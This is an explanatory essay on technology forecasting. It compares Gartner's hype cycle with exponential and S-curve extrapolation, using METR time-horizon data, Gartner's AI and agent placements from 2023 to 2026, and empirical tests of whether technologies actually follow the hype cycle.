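# Hype Cycles and Exponential Extrapolation in Technology Forecasting

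## The hype cycle, the exponential and the S-curve

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, who will use it, and when. Forecasters often use two curves. The first is the hype cycle, a chart from the research and advisory firm Gartner that shows expectations about a new technology climbing to a peak, collapsing and partly recovering. The second is the exponential trend, which forecasters draw by taking a quantity that has grown by a steady percentage each year, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and extending the line. People now use both curves in arguments about the future of AI.

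Most readers have probably heard the hype-cycle version, that AI is in the trough and will recover. In a January forecast from Gartner (2026), analyst John-David Lovelock placed AI in the "Trough of Disillusionment throughout 2026" and argued that companies would not scale it up until its returns became more predictable. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, called the investors' backlash a reality check that every major technology cycle needs. Stringham cited a November Bank of America survey in which a record net 38% of fund managers thought companies were overinvesting in AI.

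In the exponential version, AI doubles every few months and will soon do everything. The doubling time usually comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days counting only models from 2023 on, and every 89 days counting only those from 2024 on. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, compares the present to February 2020, when most people still thought the talk of a new virus was overblown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, states the assumption more explicitly. If AI's acceleration of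 AI research compounds, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

The hype cycle and the exponential could both be right, though they sound like opposite views, because the first is about what people believe and the second is about what machines can do. Discussions of both tend to mix in a third quantity, how much people use the technology.

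### Expectations, capability and adoption

Expectations are what people believe a technology will do. They show up in forecasts, news coverage, investment and prices. Capability is what the technology can do now, by a stated measure. Adoption is how many people or organisations use it, and how much. The three can move independently, even in opposite directions. In an invented example, a company sells a robot that picks goods off warehouse shelves.

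| Year | Expectations: analysts' forecast of warehouses using it in year 10 | Capability: share of goods it picks without help | Adoption: warehouses using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 60% | 20 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 75% | 200 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 85% | 150 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 80% | 600 |

In year 2, customers complain that a quarter of the goods still need a person, and analysts cut their forecast to a tenth, even though the robot has improved and ten times as many warehouses use it. In year 3, after an accident, some insurers withdraw cover and a quarter of the sites switch their robots off, but the robot improves again and forecasts rise slightly. In year 4, the maker replaces it with a cheaper model that picks slightly worse, and sales and forecasts jump.

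The figures for AI diverge in similar ways. In the January announcement that put AI in the trough, Gartner also forecast worldwide AI spending of $2.52 trillion in 2026, up 44% on the year before. In May, Gartner (2026) raised the forecast to $2.59 trillion. If investment reflects expectations, the difference between buyers' and providers' expectations mostly explains why spending is growing during a trough. Lovelock was describing companies that buy AI, whereas just over half of the extra spending in the January forecast was for infrastructure, which Gartner attributed to technology providers building the foundations for AI.

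According to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) are at the peak of the hype cycle, yet only 17% of organisations had deployed any, while more than 60% expected to within two years. Adoption figures also depend on how adoption is defined. A Gartner survey found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first approach".

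None of these percentages measures capability, as Gartner's own analysts suggest. In an October article on the latest AI chart, Gartner (2026) reported that concerns about generative AI had moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and cover their costs.

A capability figure means little unless readers know what it measures. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. AI capability may therefore double every few months on one measure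 while AI remains far from being able to do everything.

### The hype cycle

In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst who had joined Gartner the year before, noticed the pattern that became the hype cycle. Interest in a new technology and press coverage of it would rise and then fall, often to nothing, and a year or two later the technology would begin to reappear. Mark Raskino, who later wrote a book on the subject with Fenn, recounts this in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* and says Fenn was reading *The Lord of the Rings* when the phases got their names. Fenn set out the idea in a report called *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*, and the chart was popular enough that Gartner began publishing it every year. In a later summary quoted by Marketoonist (2022), Fenn said the backlash lasts "until somebody gets it right, often Apple, and then mass adoption."

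The hype cycle has five phases. At the Innovation Trigger (originally the "Technology Trigger"), a breakthrough, demonstration or launch gets people talking, usually before any usable product exists. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, a few success stories circulate, along with many failures, and there is more hype than proof. Products at this stage tend to be costly and awkward. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) gives the example of Bluetooth headsets, which sold for $200 in 2002, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to end up costing about $5.

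Then trials disappoint, press coverage turns negative, suppliers merge or fail, and the technology slides into the Trough of Disillusionment. The surviving suppliers keep improving their products. On the Slope of Enlightenment, second- and third-generation versions appear, and a wider range of companies work out where the technology helps and where it does not. The Plateau of Productivity begins when mainstream adoption takes off.

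The name "plateau of productivity" is misleading because expectations level off at that stage, not adoption. Linden and Fenn put adoption at well under 5% of the potential market when the slope of enlightenment begins and at about 30% when the plateau begins. They describe the start of the plateau as the steepest part of the adoption curve.

Gartner has changed what the axes measure over the years. The 2003 chart plotted visibility against maturity. In the text accompanying its AI chart, *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), Gartner now describes the vertical axis as measuring expectations and the horizontal axis as relating them to the "proven value of that innovation over time". Raskino explains the change by saying that visibility is only a symptom of people's belief in the innovation's future value.

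Even so, the line reflects capability and use as well as expectations, especially in its right half. Raskino describes it as two curves, a wave of social excitement that rises and fades, followed by a slower build-up of actual use. Linden and Fenn likewise attribute the first hump mainly to media speculation and the later rise to better performance and growing adoption.

The horizontal axis doesn't give dates either. Gartner now says technologies commonly take three to five years to pass through the whole cycle. Linden and Fenn gave five to eight years for a normal technology, two to four for a fast one and up to two decades for a slow one, and Raskino spoke of ten to thirty years. Knowing that AI is in the trough is therefore not enough to predict when it will come out.

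It also leaves open which kind of AI is meant. Stringham is sympathetic to the model but thinks it a mistake to treat AI as a single point on the curve, and Gartner's charts support this view. Lovelock placed AI as a whole in the trough, while colleagues placed agents at the peak. Digital Today reports that the firm's 2026 chart for generative AI placed coding assistants on the slope and none of its 30 technologies on the plateau.

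A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* concedes that some technologies never leave the trough, so the hype cycle doesn't guarantee that AI will recover. Linden and Fenn instead listed AI among the "phoenix" technologies, which repeatedly cycle between enthusiasm and disillusionment.

Amara's law, an older saying, similarly holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was a policy analyst at the Stanford Research Institute and then president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, found the occasion unclear, with colleagues suggesting the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was already circulating by 1965, when J.C.R. Licklider, a pioneer of computing,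 quoted a version and called it "a modern maxim". That version took one year as the short run and five or ten years as the long run.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) traces the bias to two separate habits of excited people, who forget the mundane reasons why a new technology has little immediate impact and overlook how consequences compound. The law is hard to refute because Amara did not say how long the short run is. People who think AI is overrated and people who think it is underrated both quote it.

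### Exponential growth and the logistic curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period, which means its doubling time is constant. If it grows by a fraction g per year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), or about ten years at 7% growth and one year at 100%. Conversely, a quantity that doubles every T years is multiplied by 2^(1/T) each year. METR's doubling time of 196 days gives a factor of about 3.6 a year, while 131 days gives 6.9 and 89 days gives 17. Over two years, the factors are about 13, 48 and 290, so a seemingly modest difference in doubling time changes the forecast substantially.

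Forecasters usually plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale. In superexponential growth, which is the case Cotra has in mind, the percentage growth rate rises, so doubling times shrink and the line bends upward.

Most things that grow eventually run into a limit. An S-curve describes growth that starts almost exponentially, slows, and flattens at a level known as the ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve, or sigmoid:

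dx/dt = r x (1 − x)

Here x is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, t is time, and r is the growth rate at the very start. While x is small, the factor (1 − x) is close to 1, and what remains, dx/dt = r x, is plain exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / r. As x approaches 1 the same factor approaches zero and growth stops. The product x(1 − x) is greatest at x = ½, so absolute growth is fastest at half the ceiling. That moment is the inflection point. (At 30% of the ceiling a logistic curve already grows at 84% of its top speed, which fits Linden and Fenn's account of the plateau tolerably well.)

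The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with a logistic curve that has the same starting value, the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Its logarithm (base 10) | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic: gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
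| 4 | 16 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.5 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 | 39.3 | 14.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 2.1 | 56.4 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 2.4 | 72.1 | 15.7 |
| 9 | 512 | 2.7 | 83.8 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 91.2 | 7.4 |

The logarithm of the exponential curve rises by the same 0.3 every year, so it plots as a straight line. The logistic curve passes its inflection point between years 6 and 7, so its yearly gain is still increasing in year 5. Its percentage growth falls from the start, from 98% in the first year to 76% in the fifth. Growth in year 5 can therefore be correctly described as speeding up or slowing down, depending on which measure is used.

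### Where forecasts go wrong

In year 4, the exponential is at 16 and the S-curve is at 13.9, a gap of 13%. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, and a forecaster could not use a single measurement that uncertain to tell the curves apart. But by year 10 the curves differ by a factor of eleven, so a forecaster who wrongly assumes either unlimited growth or a ceiling of 100 will be too high or too low by that factor. METR declines to fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no slowing, and when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

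A forecaster can call the plateau too early even when the ceiling is real. Someone who spots the slowdown in year 5 has read the data correctly, but the quantity will still rise fourfold. A measure can also become unreliable while growth continues. A test with too few hard tasks left will show a levelling-off even if the systems keep improving. METR marks its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

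The remaining error is to mistake a peak in hype for a peak in capability. Stringham's survey measured fund managers' opinions of corporate spending, not the capability of AI systems. Linden and Fenn say that hype usually peaks while products are still poor and almost nobody uses them. If they are right, most of a successful technology's improvement comes after the peak, so a collapse in expectations is weak evidence that capability has stopped growing.

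## Placing a technology on the hype cycle

To use the hype cycle, a forecaster must first work out where a technology is on it. Gartner has no formula for this. According to Linden and Fenn, its analysts reach a consensus about how much hype a technology attracts and how mature it is. Early on the curve, when they know little else, they rely mainly on the hype. Once they have information about performance and adoption, they give the hype less weight. Analysts may therefore use different kinds of evidence to place two technologies on the same chart.

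### Gartner's method

Gartner produces more than 130 charts a year, covering over 1,900 innovations, according to Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. Gartner says the charts draw on research, surveys and conversations with technology suppliers and its own clients. The speaker in Gartner's video on the hype cycle, for example, says generative AI is entering the trough and that this "appears to be really true" in conversations with clients around the world. Such conversations are a good way to learn what corporate buyers think, but they reveal much less about students or small firms, few of whom pay for Gartner's advice. In a notice on its publications, Gartner describes them as opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact".

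Linden and Fenn list the signs that mark each phase.

| Phase | Products | Suppliers and funding | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation Trigger | Laboratory prototypes | Researchers and start-ups, perhaps with some early venture capital | None |
| Peak | First generation, expensive, needing customisation | More and more small suppliers; early investors consider selling | Almost none |
| Trough | Improving in response to early complaints | Mergers and failures; later investors can buy in cheaply | Under 5% |
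| Slope | Second and third generation, with supporting tools | Survivors seek late rounds of funding | From under 5% to about 30% |
| Plateau | Ready to use out of the box | Other companies build products around the technology | About 30% and rising |

The adoption thresholds are approximate. A version of the list from the Kentucky Department of Education has the plateau starting at 20 to 30%.

Gartner also rates each technology's benefit, from low to transformational, and estimates how many years it will take to reach the plateau, in bands such as two to five or five to ten. Neither can be inferred from the technology's position on the curve. Digital Today reports that on the 2026 generative AI chart, Gartner singled out tools against deepfakes and impersonation as having some of the greatest potential, but expected them to take five to ten years to mature. It expected AI models specialised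 for fields such as medicine or law to take two to five years.

Gartner labels some technologies "obsolete before plateau" instead of giving a number of years, which means that it expects something else to overtake them. This is a much stronger prediction than a place in the trough. Linden and Fenn give analogue high-definition television, which lost to digital, as an example of a technology overtaken before it reached the plateau.

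Linden and Fenn judge how fast a technology will move by the obstacles it faces. Fast technologies are valuable and simple to use, run on existing infrastructure, have several strong suppliers and spread quickly from consumers to companies. Slow ones need scarce skills, new infrastructure, regulation or a redesign of how a business works, or they inspire "a science-fiction-style fascination" far ahead of what they can do. Generative AI arguably has traits from both lists. Anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT, but companies that wanted more from the technology had to find skilled staff and rearrange their work. Linden and Fenn say that fast technologies bypass the peak and the trough, so whether generative AI should have a trough depends on which list fits it better.

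A technology's position also depends on the chart and the use. Linden and Fenn placed speech recognition on the slope for call centres but in the trough for desktop computers. They add that companies may learn to deploy a technology before they learn to manage it well, and it will then be further along on a chart about building software than on one about running software.

### Counting instead of judging

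Several researchers have tried to replace the analysts' judgement with data. Järvenpää and Mäkinen (2008), in *Empirically detecting the hype cycle with the life cycle indicators*, used life-cycle indicators to look for the curve in three technologies. These indicators are counts of publications about a technology as it develops, typically research papers first, then patents, then news stories. Choi and Geum (2025), in *Quantifying the Hype Cycle*, objected that Gartner's chart rests on expert opinion and lacks a quantitative foundation. They propose measuring technological advancement, the market and expectations separately, then grouping technologies by the shapes of the resulting graphs.

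The difficulty is that each count stands for something different.

| Indicator | What it mainly reflects | A common problem |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | Expectations | Praise and alarm both add to the count |
| Searches | Public attention | People stop searching for a product once they know where to find it |
| Tone of social media posts | Opinion among people who post | They may not be the people who buy |
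| Research papers | Scientific effort | Research can grow with no product in sight |
| Patents | Companies' development work | Applications usually become public only after 18 months |
| Venture capital | Investors' expectations | A few huge deals can dominate the total |
| Website visits | Adoption | Visits miss use inside other products and vary with the season |

Even a single indicator can give different results in different countries. In *Hypesyklin tunnistaminen tietyistä jätteenkäsittelyteknologioista*, a Finnish master's thesis on waste treatment, Rantanen (2016) counted news stories about a range of technologies in several countries. Two technologies closely followed the hype curve in the United States, and two different ones did in Germany. Brazil produced too few articles to show any trend, possibly because of the sources in the news database.

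Generative AI is a better-documented case of conflicting indicators. In *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Truong (2025) scored the tone of tweets about ChatGPT and similar tools from the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release, on a scale from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The average score rose to about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 a month later and settled near 0.27. Truong interprets this as a complete hype cycle, including the plateau.

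If so, generative AI had finished the cycle by about 10 March 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Truong's data fit the curve, but many things that become popular will rise, dip and settle. The tone of the tweets also stayed positive throughout, which is mild for a trough of disillusionment. Truong notes that the number of tweets began to recover after day 30, just as their tone was getting worse. Generative AI's apparent position on the cycle at that point therefore depended on whether one counted the tweets or scored their tone.

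Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026) used other data in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom* and reached a different conclusion. They asked whether public indicators confirmed Gartner's view that generative AI was entering a phase of declining investment and interest. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works, lists five indicators: venture capital, new start-ups, website traffic, Google searches and worldwide news coverage. News coverage fluctuated, but overall the indicators pointed to growth. Venture investment in generative AI kept rising even as overall venture funding slowed.

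Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, which the researchers suspect was due to university holidays. An analyst relying on traffic data in August 2023 could easily have announced the trough two years before Gartner did.

Mora-López and colleagues call their work exploratory. The hype cycle rises twice, once towards the peak and again on the slope, so rising investment and attention would be expected in either place. The study's data are evidence against a trough in investment and interest, but they don't show whether generative AI was still near the peak, already on the slope or skipping phases altogether. The researchers take the last possibility seriously because companies released generative AI free to individuals instead of selling it only to corporate clients.

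### Generative AI and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

On Gartner's charts, generative AI followed the usual order. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath products like ChatGPT, were already near the peak in 2022, according to Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner’s AI hype*. According to an unsigned summary, *Gartner’s 2024 AI Hype Cycle*, expectations of generative AI peaked in 2023 and began to fall in 2024. By mid-2025 generative AI was sliding into the trough, and JikGuard's *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle report* (2025) gives Gartner's estimate that it would reach the plateau in about two to five years.

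AI agents followed about two years later. In the Gartner video, which is undated but seems to be from 2024, the speaker called multiagent systems (several agents working together) "quite early on the curve". Gartner (2025) placed agents at the peak by August 2025, and the company kept agentic AI there in 2026.

| Year | Generative AI | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At the peak | |
| 2024 | Just past the peak | Multiagent systems early on the rise |
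| 2025 | Entering the trough | At the peak |
| 2026 | Some applications on the slope, nothing on the plateau | At the peak |

The 2026 entry for generative AI is less tidy than the others because it comes from Gartner's separate chart for the field, which places 30 technologies individually. In May, four months after Lovelock placed AI as a whole in the trough, none of them had reached the plateau. By July, in *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), Gartner described large language models as the most mature technology on the chart and expected assistants and generative AI applications to reach the plateau "soon".

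Use of ChatGPT grew eightfold while generative AI went from the peak into the trough. Tech.eu (2025), in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, put its weekly users at 100 million in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI (2026), in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, reported 1.2 billion weekly users across the company. Capability also rose, judging by METR's time horizons.

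Gartner's adoption figures are hard to reconcile with its hype cycle positions, at least under Linden and Fenn's 2003 thresholds. According to Digital Today's summary, more than half of the target market had already adopted either generative AI applications or the foundation models beneath them (the wording is ambiguous). The thresholds put the start of the plateau at about 30% adoption, so whichever of the two was meant would have passed that point, but Gartner placed neither on the plateau.

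Placing agents at the peak raises a similar problem. Linden and Fenn expect almost no adoption there, but the finding that 17% of organisations had deployed agents would put them partway up the slope. In this case Gartner reasonably answers that most of these deployments are narrow in scope. A company with one agent sorting support tickets counts towards the 17% as much as a company that runs half its operations on agents.

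### What the trough label described

The best defence of Gartner's placement is that it measures companies' return on investment, and generative AI did disappoint on that measure. Gartner defines the trough as the phase in which early adopters report "performance issues and low ROI". Its clients are organisations deciding what to buy, so they need to know about returns. eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025) quotes the evidence behind the 2025 position. Organisations had spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI projects in 2024, and fewer than 30% of the people leading their AI work said their chief executives were happy with the return. These disappointing returns are consistent with hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT every week.

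Gartner's figures on failed projects also support this reading. Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept, or trial stage, by the end of 2025. Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024) lists the expected reasons as poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* later put the share at 50% or more by the end of the previous year, for the same reasons. Gartner's July 2026 article also forecasts that at least half of generative AI projects will overrun their budgets through 2028 because of poor design choices and a lack of operational know-how.

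These numbers may not be as bad as they seem, because companies run trials partly to find out which ideas to drop. To know whether 50% is high, we would need the abandonment rate for other kinds of software project at the same stage, and preferably the value of the projects that survived. Unclear business value and weak risk controls are also not evidence that the models had stopped improving.

The defence still has a problem, because Gartner's description of the trough covers more than returns. In the version that eDiscovery Today reproduces, interest wanes and producers of the technology "shake out or fail". Mora-López and colleagues tested that part, and it doesn't seem to have come true for generative AI. According to Esade, investment continued to grow, as did the number of AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion. So the trough label described corporate buyers' returns fairly well, but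 not investment or public interest.

It is unclear whether placing agents at the peak helps predict how they will turn out. In 2025 Gartner justified the placement by citing heightened interest, "ambitious projections and speculative promises", all of which concern expectations. In October 2026 Gartner expected companies to cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls.

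The same article repeats the 17% and the figure of more than 60% that expect to deploy agents within two years. Both figures predate October. They come from Gartner's 2026 survey of technology executives and appeared in its earlier article on agents. To reach 60%, adoption would have to more than triple in two years, the steepest planned rise of any emerging technology in that survey. The forecast of cancellations doesn't rule this out, because the 60% is a share of organisations, while the 40% is a share of projects. A company that cancels two agents and keeps a third still counts towards adoption. Agents could follow generative AI into the trough with far more users than they have now.

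### Signs of a bad placement

The simplest check is to look for the same entry on earlier charts. If it isn't there, the technology may have changed its name. Foundation models were near the peak in 2022, generative AI was at the peak in 2023, and AI agents, which mostly run on the same kind of model, were there in 2025 and 2026. These could be three hype cycles in a row, but they could equally be one technology that has stayed near the peak for most of five years while the excitement moved from the models to their uses. Linden and Fenn already had "intelligent agents" on their 2003 list of technologies that keep returning.

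Technologies that split or merge are also hard to place on the hype cycle. Linden and Fenn describe how grid computing, which links many computers into one system, split into commercial and scientific versions, and how parts of machine learning and statistics combined into data mining. After a split, an analyst can move the successful version forward on the curve and leave the other behind, so the original forecast can no longer be shown to be wrong.

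A technology may also disappear from the chart. In the Gartner video, the speaker says analysts regularly ask whether a missing technology became obsolete or "fold[ed] into something else". The chart doesn't show which happened, though the difference matters a lot to anyone who bet on the technology. Linden and Fenn mention push technology, which delivers information without the user asking for it and survived as a feature of other products. They also classed video on demand as a "ghost", a technology that basically works but too few people want. It later became one of the main ways people watch television, but it is usually called streaming, so a forecaster who followed only the old name would have missed it.

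Finally, a category may be too broad to have a single position on the curve. Campus Technology reported in August 2024 that AI had "hit rock bottom" on Gartner's hype cycle, but the entry in the trough was cloud AI services, whose customers had complained about capacity and reliability. Generative AI was just past the peak. In its article on agents, Gartner places agentic AI at the peak but says it is "not a single technology category", with parts spread across the curve and maturing at different speeds. A company deciding whether to buy a customer-support agent needs to know the position of customer-support agents, which could be well ahead of or behind the category as a whole.

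## Testing whether technologies follow the hype cycle

Knowing that a technology is at the peak or in the trough helps a forecaster only if technologies in that position usually do the same thing next. Gartner has published its charts since 1995, so anyone with a collection of old ones can check whether they do. Few people have, and most of them concluded that technologies go through the full sequence of peak, trough and recovery less often than the chart implies.

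### Following technologies from chart to chart

In late 2016, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany looked for a review of Gartner's old charts, found none, and wrote his own, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had very different fates. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped remarking on it, "emergent computing" vanished, and speech recognition, which had looked almost ready, took decades longer. Mullany then went through every chart for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle".

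The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data. It estimated that only "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies went from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fell into the trough, it estimated that six in ten did not rise again. Many others succeeded without any trough. Cloud computing, for example, went "from zero to hero in a pretty straight line".

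These are the most useful figures available, but they are rough. The Economist did not say how many technologies it had followed or how it defined widespread adoption, and the definition matters a lot. The article lists 3D printers among the technologies that never recovered, which is fair for home printers but not for factory ones. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the newspaper it was hard to say anything definitive with "vibe-based data".

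The academic researchers Steinert and Leifer had already tried a narrower test in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010). They combined Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009 and looked at how Gartner had treated the 46 technologies on them. They compared Gartner's account of three of these technologies (tidal power, solar panels and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it) with counts of news articles and searches. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base the curve on a mathematical model.

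They mainly criticize Gartner's method. Three technologies are too few to establish how often the curve fits, and seven years is a short time in the energy industry. Linden and Fenn allowed slow technologies up to two decades to finish the cycle, so an energy technology that hadn't finished by 2009 may have needed longer.

In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found "incongruences" in the company's reports. They suggested keeping the idea of hype, though not necessarily the hype cycle, by looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries and adding them to existing models of how technologies develop. Researchers would then have to find a recovery in the data before claiming that one had occurred.

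A larger study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, seems to support the hype cycle. It analysed 151 technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017, and Truong cites it as showing that most of them passed through all five phases before people widely accepted them. That is hard to reconcile with The Economist's figure of a fifth. It would also be surprisingly quick, since the study covers ten years of charts and Raskino spoke of ten to thirty years for the whole cycle. The study calculated indices that rank technologies against each other rather than testing the curve, so Truong's reading of it is weak evidence that technologies follow the curve.

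A more basic problem with every count that relies on Gartner's charts is that analysts must place each technology they chart somewhere on the same curve. If a technology's reputation improves steadily for ten years and analysts move it a little to the right each year, it will appear to have passed through a trough that never happened. Counts like The Economist's may therefore overstate how many technologies follow the cycle. Entries that disappear or first appear partway along the curve are better evidence against the model. Smartphones, for instance, appeared on the slope in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak.

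### Measuring expectations outside the charts

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring expectations themselves, usually for one technology at a time. A well-studied case is the stationary fuel cell, which supplies a building with electricity and heat. Hype was high in 2001, then expectations fell sharply and disappointment set in, much as Gartner's curve would predict. But the companies and researchers working on fuel cells largely carried on. People expected less of the technology itself but kept the broader beliefs that had justified working on it. The institutions that had grown up around the field also helped keep the work going.

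Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, found that some kinds of organisation were more sensitive than others to the change in expectations. The fuel cell case supports the first half of the hype cycle, in which expectations rise and then fall. It also shows that research and development does not have to decline when expectations do. Continued development is not evidence of recovery, however, because a technology can be developed steadily for years and still fail to find a market.

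Other studies suggest that hype doesn't have one standard shape. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares hybrid cars, which run on ordinary petrol, with fuel cell cars, which need hydrogen stations. It concludes that promoters have a strong incentive to raise expectations when a technology depends on new infrastructure, and that the shape of the hype depends on how complex the technology is. Eighteen years after Fenn's first report, van Lente, Spitters and Peine still described their comparison in *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) as a step "towards a theory".

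The hype cycle may also influence the outcomes used to test it. Van Lente and colleagues note that researchers who study expectations emphasise their "performative" force, meaning that expectations change what people do. According to Steinert and Leifer, the hype cycle strongly influences the technology strategy and investments of large companies. If companies stop buying a technology because Gartner has put it in the trough, the placement will look accurate partly because of its effect on buyers.

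*Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024), a large study, tests a related life cycle by examining the order in which surprise, suspense and popularity peak for new connections between technologies. About 45% of the connections followed the standard order, with surprise first and popularity last. In another 23%, often involving older or foundational technologies, popularity peaked first. The study doesn't test Gartner's curve directly, because the standard order has no trough followed by a recovery, but even this looser pattern fitted fewer than half of the connections.

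### Why the model is hard to refute

The hype cycle is hard to test partly because its vertical axis has no units. Gartner does not say how far expectations must fall before a technology is in the trough, so nobody can show that a technology hasn't reached it. A researcher can choose a measure, such as news stories, but Gartner's defenders can always reply that it was the wrong one. Measures can also disagree, as when the number of tweets about generative AI and their tone moved in opposite directions within a few months.

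The cycle also has no fixed length. *A model for picking technology winners?* (Davidson, 2009) described the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle, as seeming to linger in the trough. Its makers had promised a new form of transport for everybody, but it was unsafe on most roads, many towns banned it from pavements, and it ended up being used by warehouse staff, police officers and guided tours. The Segway could be called a technology waiting to recover, a failure, or a modest success that had already reached its plateau. All three descriptions fit the hype cycle, and because the cycle sets no deadline for recovery, poor sales could never rule out the first.

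Recoveries are also hard to count because Gartner can move, rename or drop entries. A study will underestimate the model's accuracy if it counts every missing entry as a failure, and overestimate it if it leaves them all out.

Another problem is survivorship bias, the tendency to judge from the cases that lasted. Mullany argued that people remember successful technologies more easily because they are surrounded by them, and that they unconsciously remember their past predictions as better than they were. The examples people give for the hype cycle also tend to be technologies that survived a crash. In the British railway mania, share prices crashed, but the companies used the money they had raised to build the network. After the dotcom crash of 2000, which The Economist says brought down 135 big internet companies, the fibre-optic cables that telecoms firms had paid for became the basis of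 today's internet.

The stories of the railways and the internet are true, but people tell them because both technologies recovered. A sceptic could just as easily list carbon nanotubes and Web3, an attempt to rebuild the internet around blockchains, and conclude that hyped technologies always fail. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by tracing what happened to every technology on an old hype cycle chart, including the forgotten ones.

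The objection that the hype cycle can't be refuted applies to the curve, but not to all the predictions Gartner publishes with it. The best examples of testable predictions are its estimates of how long technologies will take to reach the plateau. If Gartner said in 2016 that a technology would reach the plateau in two to five years, it should have done so by 2021. The label "obsolete before plateau" is testable too, because a technology with that label could still succeed.

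### The hype cycle as a buying guide

Defenders of the hype cycle can also say that it was meant as a guide for companies deciding when to buy, not as a law. Reviewing Fenn and Raskino's book *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, Davidson explains that a company that buys too early gets a technology that doesn't work, and one that buys too late loses its chance of an advantage over competitors. In between, prices may fall, people learn how to use the technology, and other companies produce whatever it needs to work well. Davidson therefore recommends a series of small prototypes, so that a company can learn at each stage without committing too much money.

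This is sensible advice. Walmart once demanded that all its suppliers put radio tags on their goods, but problems with using the tags greatly slowed adoption. A supplier that had started with a small trial would have lost less. But the advice depends only on early products often being poor and overpriced, which can be true whether or not expectations follow Gartner's curve.

The book warns against four mistakes: adopting too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late and hanging on too long. A company that owns a disappointing technology could give up too soon or hang on too long. To judge which is the greater danger, it needs to know whether the technology will recover, and it can't learn that from the curve.

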